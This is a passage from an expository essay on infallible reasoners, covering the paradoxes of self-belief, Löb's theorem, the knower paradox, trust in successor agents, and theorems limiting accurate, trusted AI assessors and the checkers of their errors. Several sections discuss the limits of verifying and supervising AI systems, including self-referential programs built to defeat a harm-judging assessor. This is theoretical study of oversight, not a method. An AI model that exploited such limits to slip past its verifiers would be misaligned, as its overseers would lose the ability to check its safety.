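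The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, makes a similar belief look reasonable. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each of them, but writes in the preface that some mistakes surely remain. If the claims are independent and there are enough of them, a mistake is likely even though each claim is almost certainly true. It seems reasonable for her to believe each claim and to expect a mistake, but these beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the rest of the book is true, the preface is false.

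A ban on false belief therefore rules out a combination of beliefs that many people find reasonable. The author can comply by having no opinion on whether the book contains a mistake, or by giving a probability instead. She isn't claiming that the book is perfect, so it would be odd to take her silence as arrogance.

An infallible believer can admit to ignorance, although it cannot admit to error. Steinsvold also argues that a consistent believer is never wrong to admit that its beliefs are incomplete. Suppose that S never believes both a proposition and its denial, and that S believes there is some truth it does not believe. If S believed every truth, it would be true that S believed every truth, so S would believe that as well and contradict itself. S must therefore be missing a truth.

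In KD45, the usual logic of idealised rational belief, an agent cannot believe M either. KD45 describes agents who believe every consequence of their beliefs, never contradict themselves, and are right about what they do and do not believe. In its models, at least one world z is compatible with what the agent believes, and whatever she believes in z is true in z. M is therefore false in z. She believes only what is true in every world compatible with her beliefs, so she cannot believe M.

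Steinsvold offers two ways to keep both KD45 and the modesty axiom. The first changes how the logic interprets "at least one proposition", while the second changes how it interprets belief instead. In the first, the agent believes of each proposition that if she believes it then it is true, but she also believes that some belief of hers is false. This is much like the author's attitude to her book. However, the logic then has a law that the agent always has a false belief, so it cannot describe an infallible agent.

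### A believer with one belief

Suppose a historian has a hundred beliefs about Venice, all true, and then comes to believe M. If M is true, one of her beliefs is false, and it can only be M. If M is false, she has no false beliefs, so M must be true because it is one of her beliefs. Either way there is a contradiction.

Rönnedal, who calls anyone without false beliefs infallible, removes the beliefs about Venice. Imagine Mia, who believes only that she is not infallible.

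1. Suppose Mia is infallible. Her belief is then true, so she is not infallible.
2. Suppose she is not infallible. She then has a false belief, and since she has only one belief, it is false that she is not infallible. So she is infallible.

Rönnedal concludes that his definition is, or at least seems to be, inconsistent with the possibility of someone like Mia. He considers several replies.

One reply is to accept the contradiction. Dialetheists think that some contradictions are true, but Rönnedal points out that even they need not think this is one of them. Another reply is that nobody can believe that they are not infallible. This is a theorem of standard logics of belief, but those logics describe perfectly rational agents, and many real people do believe this about themselves.

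It may also be impossible to have just one belief, because a belief needs a web of others. Rönnedal replies that this would be at most a law of nature, whereas the paradox needs only logical or metaphysical possibility. A web of beliefs would not prevent the contradiction anyway, because in the historian's case it arises however many other beliefs she has, as long as they are all true.

A more promising reply is to put the necessity operator back into the definition, giving □∀p(Bp → p). Mia is then not infallible if she has a false belief in any possible world. Her belief that she is not infallible can therefore be true, because she might have believed something false about the weather.

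Rönnedal answers with a version of Mia whose only possible belief is that she is not infallible. If she is infallible, her belief is true, so she is not infallible. If she is not infallible, she has a false belief in some world, and it can only be this one. So she is infallible in that world and, since infallibility concerns all worlds, in every other world too. Rönnedal thinks that such a believer seems possible. This is easier to doubt than the original example, because imagining someone who has only one thought gives little reason to suppose that there could be someone incapable of having any other.

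Rönnedal prefers to block the argument by rejecting the step that applies "everything Mia believes is true" to her belief in her own infallibility. That belief is itself a generalisation about propositions. If such generalisations applied to themselves, we would have to know whether "every proposition is true" is true before we could work out whether it is true. He therefore suggests that generalisations about propositions should apply only to propositions that are not such generalisations.

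This works, but the definition no longer covers Mia's belief about her own reliability. In the three-parameter schema, D would include propositions about rain and lamps but not about whether all of the reasoner's beliefs are true. This seems acceptable in a requirement, as long as users know not to rely on what the reasoner says about its own reliability.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

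Believing that one has no false beliefs doesn't lead to the same contradiction. In the standard modal logics of knowledge, whatever S knows is true (Kp → p), and S knows this about itself (K(Kp → p)). A model with a single world satisfies both formulas. But the result changes if S can reason about its own sentences, which anyone who knows some arithmetic can do.

Kurt Gödel showed how to give each sentence of arithmetic a code number, so that "there is a proof of this sentence" becomes a statement about numbers. Let T be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. T ⊢ A means that T proves A, and Prov(A) is the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves A. Löb's theorem is then:

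**If T ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then T ⊢ A.**

T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when T already proves A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb found this theorem while answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. If B is equivalent to Prov(B), then T ⊢ Prov(B) → B, so T proves B and B is true.

The proof uses three facts about Prov:

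- (a) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ Prov(A).
- (b) T ⊢ Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
- (c) T ⊢ Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which provides, for any arithmetical property, a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Assume that T ⊢ Prov(A) → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (Prov(L) → A). In effect, L means "if T proves this sentence, then A".
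2. By (a) and (b), T ⊢ Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A).
3. Using (b) again, T ⊢ Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)).
4. By (c), T ⊢ Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)).
5. Lines 3 and 4 give T ⊢ Prov(L) → Prov(A).
6. By the assumption, T ⊢ Prov(L) → A.
7. By line 1, this is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
8. By (a), T ⊢ Prov(L), and line 6 then gives T ⊢ A.

The assumption appears only at line 6, where it turns a proof that A is provable into a proof of A.

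Now let A be the false sentence 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic therefore cannot prove, for every sentence, that if it proves the sentence then the sentence is true. Since T refutes 0 = 1, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. Such a theory therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

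The restriction applies to open questions as well as false sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the conjecture, it also doesn't prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

An infallible reasoner may be unable to prove its own infallibility. Suppose a reasoner's beliefs are the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are true, the reasoner is infallible, because arithmetical truths hold in all possible worlds. Every sentence of the form Prov(A) → A is then true, but the reasoner can neither prove nor disprove most of them. A stronger theory such as set theory can prove them all, but it cannot prove all the corresponding sentences about itself.

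### From proofs to beliefs

*Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (Schwarz, 2025) applies Löb's theorem, a result about proofs, to belief. Suppose a program could list all the mathematical sentences that a person accepts, and that these are consistent with Peano arithmetic. Everything that follows from them in Peano arithmetic then forms a theory covered by Löb's theorem. This theory cannot include the sentence stating that no contradiction follows from the person's beliefs. Schwarz also sketches a proof that does not require such a program, provided that whenever the person believes something, they believe that they believe it.

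Schwarz suggests that people therefore cannot consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. A reader objected that someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 might well believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing the complicated arithmetical sentence that expresses this. Schwarz accepted the point but still suspects that there is a real paradox.

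Löb's theorem also assumes that the reasoner draws all the consequences of its beliefs. A program could print "2 + 2 = 4" and "This program never prints 0 = 1", and then stop. Both statements are true, and the second is a belief about the program's own reliability. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the program draws no further conclusions. Infallibility doesn't require drawing them, so self-trust conflicts with deductive power rather than with freedom from error.

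### The knower

David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a similar problem for knowledge in 1960, while working on the paradox of the surprise examination. Let K(A) mean that S knows the sentence A, and suppose that S knows arithmetic.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G such that G ↔ ¬K(G). In effect, G means "S does not know this sentence".
2. Whatever S knows is true, so K(G) → G.
3. If S knew G, then G would be true, and by line 1 S would not know it. So S does not know G, and G is true.
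4. But S knows lines 1 and 2 and can follow the reasoning, so S does know G.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. The contradiction requires S to know that its own knowledge is true, at least in the case of G, and to know whatever it proves from things it knows.

An infallible believer can avoid the paradox by giving up either requirement. Suppose G instead means "S does not believe this sentence". If S believed G, the belief would be false, so an infallible S does not believe it. G is therefore true, and S misses this truth without making a mistake. Other people can work this out and believe G.

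An omniscient being cannot respond this way, because it has to know G if G is true. In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim uses the paradox to argue that the notion of omniscience is incoherent in full generality. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) draw a related conclusion about AI systems that people assume to be free of error.

Modal logic avoids the paradox by treating K as an operator, which combines with a sentence to make a longer one, instead of as a predicate, which applies to the names or code numbers of sentences. No formula contains itself, so nothing guarantees a G equivalent to ¬KG. The four lines then prove only that S cannot know such an equivalence. When K is a predicate, S must know the equivalence, because it is a theorem of arithmetic.

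Montague proved a similar result for necessity in 1963, and *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both results as generalisations of a theorem by Alfred Tarski. Many philosophers concluded that we should treat knowledge and necessity as operators. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, argues that this is not enough to avoid the paradox. Rönnedal's paradox seems to support him. Rönnedal treats belief as an operator but can still derive the contradiction because he allows quantification over all propositions.

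Self-reference can also come back if a machine knows its own program. William Reinhardt showed that a truthful machine with a reasonable knowledge of arithmetic cannot know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true. Once it knows its program, it can translate "I know A" into "this program lists A", which is a statement of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies.

Timothy Carlson proved that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which one. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful. The machine has an axiom that it knows exactly what program number n lists. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that this axiom is true for some n.

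### Not knowing what one does not know

Ada knows that she has no view about the lamp. In the usual idealised models of knowledge, whenever S does not know p, S knows that it does not know p. Economists who study games often rely on this principle, called negative introspection, to describe what players know. Binmore and Shin (2011), in *Algorithmic knowledge and game theory*, question a related assumption, that rational players can reproduce each other's reasoning.

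In *Representing the Knowledge of Turing Machines*, Shin and Williamson treat the knower as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They assume that the machine's knowledge includes arithmetic and everything that follows from what it knows, and that a program could list it all. Bacharach and Mongin (1994), in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, report that this knowledge obeys S4, a logic in which the machine knows something exactly when it knows that it knows it. But it cannot obey negative introspection, the principle that whenever the machine doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't know it.

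Suppose that whenever the machine did not know a sentence A, it knew that it did not know A. To find out whether it knew A, we could run it until it listed either A or "I don't know A." One of them would eventually appear. This would be a mechanical test for whether a sentence follows from the machine's axioms, and no such test exists for a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic.

The other argument uses Gödel's theorem. A consistent machine doesn't know that 0 = 1. With negative introspection, it would know that it doesn't know this, and so would know that it is consistent. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* also argues that no algorithm could provide negative introspection.

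This matters for systems that abstain. The learner in the bar can always tell when to answer "I don't know", because it can check whether the hypotheses on its finite list agree. A system that searches for proofs, however, may search forever without being able to conclude that no proof exists, so it cannot say "I will never know this" in every case where that is true. It can still say "I have not found a proof in an hour". A requirement that allows abstention should therefore let the system abstain after a time limit, without having to recognise every question it will never settle.

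### Trusting a successor

Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of idealised artificial agents, have asked how an agent could justify building a more capable successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

Suppose an agent runs a power station and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule.

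1. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in T that anything the successor does will be safe.
2. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. It then has to get from "T proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T allows this step only for actions that T already proves to be safe.

The agent could find the proof for each action itself, but then it would gain little from a faster successor. It wants to approve the successor without knowing in advance what the successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares name this kind of reasoning after the writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that an author cannot work out exactly what a smarter character would do.

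One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom for each sentence stating that the sentence is true if T₀ proves it, and define T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, but the fifth successor has only T₀ and can't approve another by this method. Each handover is fully justified, but there can be only finitely many, and each leaves the successor with a weaker theory. Alexander announced similar results for machines that know other machines are truthful. A machine can know this about the machines below it in a ranking. But if the machines also know some basic facts about a class of infinite numbers, the ranking can't descend forever.

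Fallenstein found a way for all the agents to use the same theory. It contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and anything the theory proves about κ can be trusted for κ − 1. If the goal is to keep the station safe for κ more steps, the agent can ensure that the next step is safe and rely on its successor for the remaining κ − 1. The line of agents no longer has to end at a known point, but the agent has proved only that the station will be safe for some unspecified number of steps, which may be fewer than its operators wanted.

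Too much trust is also dangerous. Suppose a series of agents must ensure that a button is eventually pressed, and each can leave this to its successor. If every agent trusts its successor to get the button pressed, each can decide not to press it now, and nobody ever does. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. A theory of self-trust therefore has to let agents delegate without letting them justify delegating forever.

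### Trust that is only approximate

Replacing proof with probability avoids some of these limits. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász consider a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. They require that if a sentence's probability is strictly between a and b, the system is certain that this probability is between a and b.

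Let G be the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the system gave G 0.3, it would be certain that the probability was below 0.5, so it would have to give G 1. If it gave G 0.8, it would be certain that G was false, so it would have to give G 0. It must therefore give G exactly 0.5. The system is then certain that the probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but not whether it is below 0.5.

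Christiano and his co-authors prove that coherent probabilities can meet this requirement for all sentences at once. The system can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. The proof doesn't provide a program for computing them, and a system can know its own probabilities without knowing that they are accurate.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, does provide a program. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices change each day as the program finds more proofs. The one condition on them is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

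Garrabrant and his co-authors derive a form of self-trust from this condition. Roughly, when the program supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.9, it already gives the sentence a probability of about 0.9 or more under that supposition. Otherwise, a trader could profit from the difference between its present and future prices. The program also becomes increasingly confident that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is shorter than a certain length, even if that length grows extremely quickly from day to day. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the program never proves that there is no such proof of any length.

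These guarantees hold only in the limit. The program can give badly mistaken probabilities for any finite number of days, and it is far too slow for practical use. It may eventually become reliable, but as with a system that generates a language in the limit, no one can tell from the theorem when that has happened. The program also trusts its future self without believing it infallible, since it expects its later probabilities to be good guides to the truth but does not rule out mistakes.

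## What must an error-free assessor that we trust leave unanswered?

People who rely on a reasoner can assume that it never makes mistakes, without needing it to prove its own reliability. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that, if this assumption is true, people can use it to answer some questions that the reasoner must leave open.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

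Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that either answers a question or abstains. They define three properties:

- Accurate: whenever the system answers, the answer is correct. If the system uses randomness, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- Trusted: everyone in some group H assumes that the system is accurate.
- Human-level: if a human has a provably correct solution to a question, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

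They prove that no system can have all three. Accuracy covers every question anyone could ask the system, so it is a form of infallibility, not just an absence of past mistakes. Neither accuracy nor trust implies the other, because a system might be accurate without anyone having established this, and people might trust a system whose mistakes their tests may have missed. The theorem applies whether the trust comes from a proof, testing or both.

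The definition of "human-level" is very demanding. A system that outperformed every mathematician on all questions but one would not meet it if a person could provably solve the remaining question and the system never could.

### A program that loops if the assessor approves it

Suppose that an assessor A judges whether programs halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. It answers "halts", "does not halt" or "I don't know", and it always gives one of these in the end. Now consider a program G:

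1. Run A on the code of G.
2. If A answers "halts", loop forever.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a machine know its own code, also lets G refer to its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan then argue as follows.

1. Suppose A answers that G halts. G then loops forever, so the answer is false.
2. A is accurate, so it does not answer that G halts.
3. G therefore reaches its last instruction and stops.
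4. Since G halts, "does not halt" would also be false, so A must abstain.

The people in H can follow this argument and conclude that G halts. They have answered a question that A cannot answer, so A is not human-level.

The argument relies on trust in A at line 2. Without that trust, we could conclude only that if A is accurate, then G halts, which A could also prove. People who trust A can add the premise that A is accurate and conclude that G halts. But if A used the same premise to answer "halts", G would loop forever and the premise would be false.

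The people in H don't need to be cleverer than A. Their only advantage is that G runs A and doesn't consult them. Suppose G instead telephoned a mathematician called Nadia, read her its own code, and looped forever if she said it halts. If Nadia never makes mistakes, she cannot say that G halts, but colleagues who trust her can say so.

### Assessors that may never finish

Trust isn't necessary in this simple version, because A always gives an answer. Anyone can run it on G, see that it abstains, and conclude that G stops. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a general version for assessors that may use randomness or run forever, where trust is much harder to replace.

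In the general version, A judges whether a program halts on every input. A trace is a step-by-step record of a run. G now takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed trace T of A judging P:

1. If T is not a valid trace of A judging P, output 0.
2. If T ends with the verdict that P always halts, run P on the pair (P, T), and output "Not" followed by P's output.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

G can check a trace in finite time, so it could run forever only while running P. But it runs P only if A has certified that P always halts. So if A is accurate, G halts on every input.

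Suppose an accurate A certified G in some trace. Given its own code and this trace, G would have to output "Not" followed by its own output on the same input. No finite output equals itself with an extra word in front, so no such trace exists. A therefore has no chance of certifying G, even if it chooses its answers partly at random.

G has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody could test them all to establish that it always halts. But people who trust A can prove this in a few lines.

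### Plans, time limits and harmful programs

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, the task of finding a series of moves from a starting state to a goal, or proving that there is none. They turn the run of a program into a planning problem in which each state is a snapshot of the program, each move is one step of the run, and the goal is for the program to have stopped.

Suppose a program stops if the assessor A answers that it will never stop, and otherwise loops forever. If A is accurate, the program never stops, so no plan reaches the goal. People who trust A can prove this, but A has to abstain. If A always finishes, there is also a version in which a plan exists but A cannot establish that it does.

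Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan do more than restate this, because they also have a version for questions that a computer can always settle. For example, a computer can find out whether a program halts within T steps by running it for T steps.

Consider a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself halts within T steps. It stops if A answers "no" and otherwise loops forever. Let c be the small, fixed number of steps the program needs besides running A. If A answered "no" in fewer than T − c steps, the program would stop before step T, and the answer would be false. A must therefore run for nearly T steps or abstain. People who trust A can answer the question with a short proof, whose length doesn't depend on T. Panigrahy and Sharan use this to show that A has the same difficulty with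 graph reachability, the problem of whether a route connects two points in a finite network.

The assessor A could also judge whether programs are harmful, meaning that they enter states listed in advance as harmful. Suppose a program runs A on its own code, enters a harmful state if A answers "harmless", and otherwise does nothing harmful. The answer "harmless" would make itself false, so an accurate A cannot give it. The program is therefore harmless, which makes "harmful" false too, and A has to abstain. The proof assumes that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself, since otherwise the program might do harm just by running A.

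The same construction works for any property that depends on what programs do, provided that some programs have it and others lack it, and that running A does not itself give a program the property. Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, covers the same range of properties.

### A version with probabilities

Relaxing accuracy to a form of calibration does not remove the problem. If A answers "halts" for a program with some probability p above zero, Panigrahy and Sharan require the program's own probability of halting to be within 0.25 of p. They set the same condition for "does not halt". This condition applies to each program separately, whereas calibration usually concerns frequencies over many cases.

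The new program runs A on itself many times and uses a statistical procedure to determine whether p is above or below one half. The program loops forever if the procedure finds that p is above one half, and stops if it finds that p is below. The procedure is right with probability at least 0.99 unless p is exactly one half, in which case it usually never finishes.

| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration requires |
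|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

A can be calibrated only if p is 0. The program then halts with probability at least 0.99, but A never answers that it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains. Their proof doesn't exclude an occasional answer of "does not halt", because the condition allows A to give this answer on up to a quarter of its runs, but that wouldn't help A be human-level.

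### Lucas, Penrose and the assumption of accuracy

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which rejects the argument, quotes his claim that any consistent system with simple arithmetic has formulae that it cannot prove "but which we can see to be true". The mathematician Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument.

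Critics reply that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's formula is true only if the system is consistent, so if people were such a system, they would have to know they were consistent before they could see that their own formula was true. Panigrahy and Sharan trace this objection back to Turing.

Their own theorem avoids the objection because it is much weaker. It separates humans only from machines that are both accurate and trusted, and it has people assume that the machine is accurate rather than see that it is. Their proof that G halts therefore depends on that assumption. If A is not accurate, it may answer that G halts. G will then loop forever, and everyone in H will have "proved" something false.

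A critic could therefore deny that the people in H have a provably correct solution. If they trust A because it has passed many tests, they have only derived the answer from an unproved premise. The objection fails if someone has proved that A is accurate, but then the people have premises that A lacks. If A works by searching for proofs, a proof of its accuracy must use axioms that A doesn't have, just as set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent but Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

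### Adding the missing answers

If we give A the answer for G, the new assessor still has to abstain on another program. Let A₁ be the same as A except that it answers "halts" when given G. If A is accurate, so is A₁. But we can write a program G₁ that runs A₁ on G₁'s own code and loops forever if A₁ answers "halts", so A₁ has to abstain on G₁. If we add that answer too, the next assessor will have to abstain on yet another program.

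Using several assessors would also leave some questions unanswered. A second assessor could certify G, but we could then write a program that runs both assessors on its own code and loops forever if either one certifies it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that a supervisor able to oversee a general AI system would itself have to be a general system, and so would need a supervisor too. It also argues that no verifier can certify the safety of such systems infallibly, completely and tractably.

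It is less clear that anyone would need the answers. G is constructed only to contradict A, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the assessor may become plausible once systems have general capabilities.

A more flexible assessor could also give people nearly everything they need. If A could answer "if I am accurate, then G halts", that answer would be true, and G would halt because A had not simply answered "halts". Anyone who trusted A could then take the one step A had left out and conclude that G halts.

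An assessor can be useful without judging every possible program. If it abstains on a program, its users can reject that program and write another that it can certify. They would sometimes reject a harmless program but never accept a harmful one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, addresses a related argument that computability theory makes it impossible to ensure that a superintelligent system is safe. It points out that the argument does not preclude practical work on the safety of future systems.

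### The same question in different words

The questions so far have mostly been about what a program will do. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar conflict in basic arithmetic. The researchers say a system reasons consistently if it always responds and, whenever it answers one wording of a problem correctly, also answers every equivalent wording correctly. A system that may abstain can answer one wording and say "I don't know" to another. They call a system "trustworthy" if it is never wrong but may abstain, which Panigrahy and Sharan call "accurate".

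One of their examples asks how to give a patient a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time, using two treatments that deliver a drug at rates that may differ. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, there are many correct answers, because the two seconds can be divided between the treatments in any way.

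A question can state each rate as a fraction or give a computer program that calculates the rate to any requested precision. Infinitely many programs calculate the same number, so each problem can be worded in infinitely many ways. Bastounis and colleagues prove five results about collections of such problems.

They begin with a specialist system that makes no mistakes. Suppose the rates are equal in only one problem in the collection, and each problem has only one wording. The system's designers can store the wording of that tie with a correct answer. For any other wording, the system calculates both rates more and more precisely until the results show which is higher. If it receives an unfamiliar wording of the tie, it calculates forever, so it never gives a wrong answer.

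The second result is that a system that answers every wording must make infinitely many mistakes, however much time and memory it has. The proof uses questions in which the programs for the two rates run the system on the question itself. Adapted to the two treatments, it works like this:

1. When asked for a rate to within 2⁻ⁿ, each program runs the system on the question for n seconds. If the system has not answered by then, the program returns 1/2.
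2. Suppose that the system answers after t seconds. If it recommends (almost) only the second treatment, the second rate is 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ and the first is 1/2. The patient should therefore have only the first treatment.
3. If the system gives any other answer, the first rate is 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ and the second is 1/2, so the patient should have only the second treatment.

Either way, the system's answer is wrong. The programs may already have returned 1/2 for the lower rate, but only when asked for a precision coarser than 2⁻ᵗ, so those results are still accurate despite the difference of 4⁻ᵗ.

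We can create as many of these questions as we like by adding more treatments with a rate of zero. Bastounis and colleagues can write a trillion of them in the programming language MATLAB, each at most 3,312 characters longer than the system's own code.

### Mistakes that a checker cannot detect

The third result is that detecting these mistakes with a separate checker is strictly harder than solving the original problems. Even giving the checker a correct answer is not enough. Suppose the checker is told that using only the first treatment is correct, but the system has recommended only the second. That recommendation is correct if the two rates are equal and wrong if the first is higher. The checker therefore has to establish that the rates are exactly equal, which it cannot do by calculating any finite number of digits.

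Randomness does not help either, because no randomised checker can be right with a probability above one half on every wording. This theorem only excludes a guarantee covering every wording, so Bastounis and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that an AI system cannot be "almost sure" that it is correct. A checker could still be right about nearly all the questions that people ask.

The fourth result is that a system can give a correct answer that no system can explain, meaning prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. Suppose the programs for the two rates search for a proof that some particular answer to the question is correct. If they find one, they lower one of the rates slightly so that this answer becomes wrong. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, because the axioms would then also prove that the answer was wrong. The rates therefore stay equal and every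 way of dividing the time is correct, but nobody can prove from the axioms that any particular one is correct. A specialist with a stored answer to this wording would still get it right.

The last result is that a system can reason consistently without ever being wrong if it can say "I don't know" and has a time limit. It calculates the rates more and more precisely until it finds a difference or runs out of time. If it finds a difference, it gives the correct answer with a proof. Otherwise, it abstains. With enough time, it can answer any wording of a problem that has only one correct answer. It always abstains on the tie, even though any division of the two seconds would be correct.

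The time limit is essential because, without it, a system that answered every problem that has a single solution and abstained on every tie would have to recognise all the ties, which no program can do. Bastounis and colleagues compare a system with a time limit to a person who tries to solve a problem for a while and then gives up.

### How far the paradox reaches

In the paradox Bastounis and colleagues describe, a program can solve every problem in the collection when each has a single fixed wording. Errors become unavoidable only when the system must also answer all the other wordings. As they point out, this differs from the usual argument from the halting problem, in which any system that always answers must make mistakes because no program can correctly answer every question about whether programs halt.

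The failures that Bastounis and colleagues construct are still self-referential, since each question contains a copy of the system's code. A system that accepted only questions shorter than its own code would never receive them. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a system with human-level intelligence could not have such a limit, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. This argument works for an idealised person with unlimited time, but real people also have limits on how much they can read.

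Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the questions need to include only the part of the code that handles arithmetic, and that systems will typically fail on much shorter questions too. They give examples of mistakes by chatbots available in 2024, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced. But these chatbots made many ordinary mistakes, so the examples are weak evidence that the paradox caused these mistakes.

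In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) uses the theorem to support changes to AI benchmarks, arguing that widely used tests encourage guessing by giving no credit for abstaining. Ravikumar does not claim that current language models reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires, and distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from practical methods, such as having a model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold.

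Both theorems allow a system that never makes mistakes, but they rule out one that also answers everything that people who trust it can prove, or every wording of a problem. A requirement could therefore ban errors everywhere but require answers only in a narrower domain. For example, if the questions about the two treatments must state both rates as ordinary fractions, a simple program can compare them exactly and never has to abstain.

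## Can the requirement be stated for degrees of belief?

So far, a reasoner could only believe a proposition, believe its denial, or abstain. Weather forecasters and many computer programs give probabilities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes full belief, which a person either has or lacks, from degrees of belief. Philosophers also call these credences and measure them from 0 to 1.

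If a forecaster has credence 0.8 in rain and the day stays dry, she has not believed a falsehood, because a credence of 0.8 is neither true nor false. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see no rain on one in five of the days to which she gave that credence. The three-parameter schema constrains only full beliefs, so it does not apply to her credence.

### Counting high credences as beliefs

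The simplest repair is to choose a threshold t, count any credence above t as a belief, and keep the ban on false beliefs. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that a sensible person can violate this ban. Suppose t is 0.99 and a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Before the draw, a sensible person has credence 0.999 that any given ticket will lose. She therefore counts as believing this of every ticket, and one of her 1,000 beliefs is false.

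She also can't safely combine these beliefs. Her credence that tickets 1 to 9 will all lose is 0.991, which is above the threshold. For tickets 1 to 10 it is only 0.99, and for all 1,000 it is 0. If she believes every conjunction of her beliefs, she ends up believing that no ticket will win, although she is certain that one will.

Kyburg himself gave up the principle that we should believe the conjunction of our beliefs. That removes the contradiction but doesn't solve the problem with the ban on false belief. With full beliefs, she could have complied by having no opinion about any ticket, but with credences she has to assign each ticket a probability. To keep all 1,000 credences at or below 0.99, she would have to give each ticket at least a 0.01 chance of winning. Those chances would add up to at least 10, but they must add up to 1. At most 100 tickets can have a chance that high, so however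 she distributes her credence, she will believe that each of at least 900 tickets will lose. One of those tickets could win, making her belief about it false, unless her credences somehow depend on the result of the draw.

Raising t to 0.9995 solves the problem for this lottery, but it returns with 10,000 tickets, and for any t below 1 some lottery is large enough to cause it. If only certainty counts as belief, the ban is consistent and conjunctions cause no problem. But the ban then allows a reasoner to be arbitrarily close to certain of something false.

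### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days to which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. This standard requires some error, because she would be badly calibrated if it rained every time she gave rain a 90 per cent chance.

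The table compares three forecasters over the same 1,000 days, 300 of which had rain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.3 every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| Dan | 0.9 on 250 days (225 wet), 0.1 on 750 days (75 wet) | Yes | 0.09 |
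| Eli | 0.8 on every wet day, 0.2 on every dry day | No | 0.04 |

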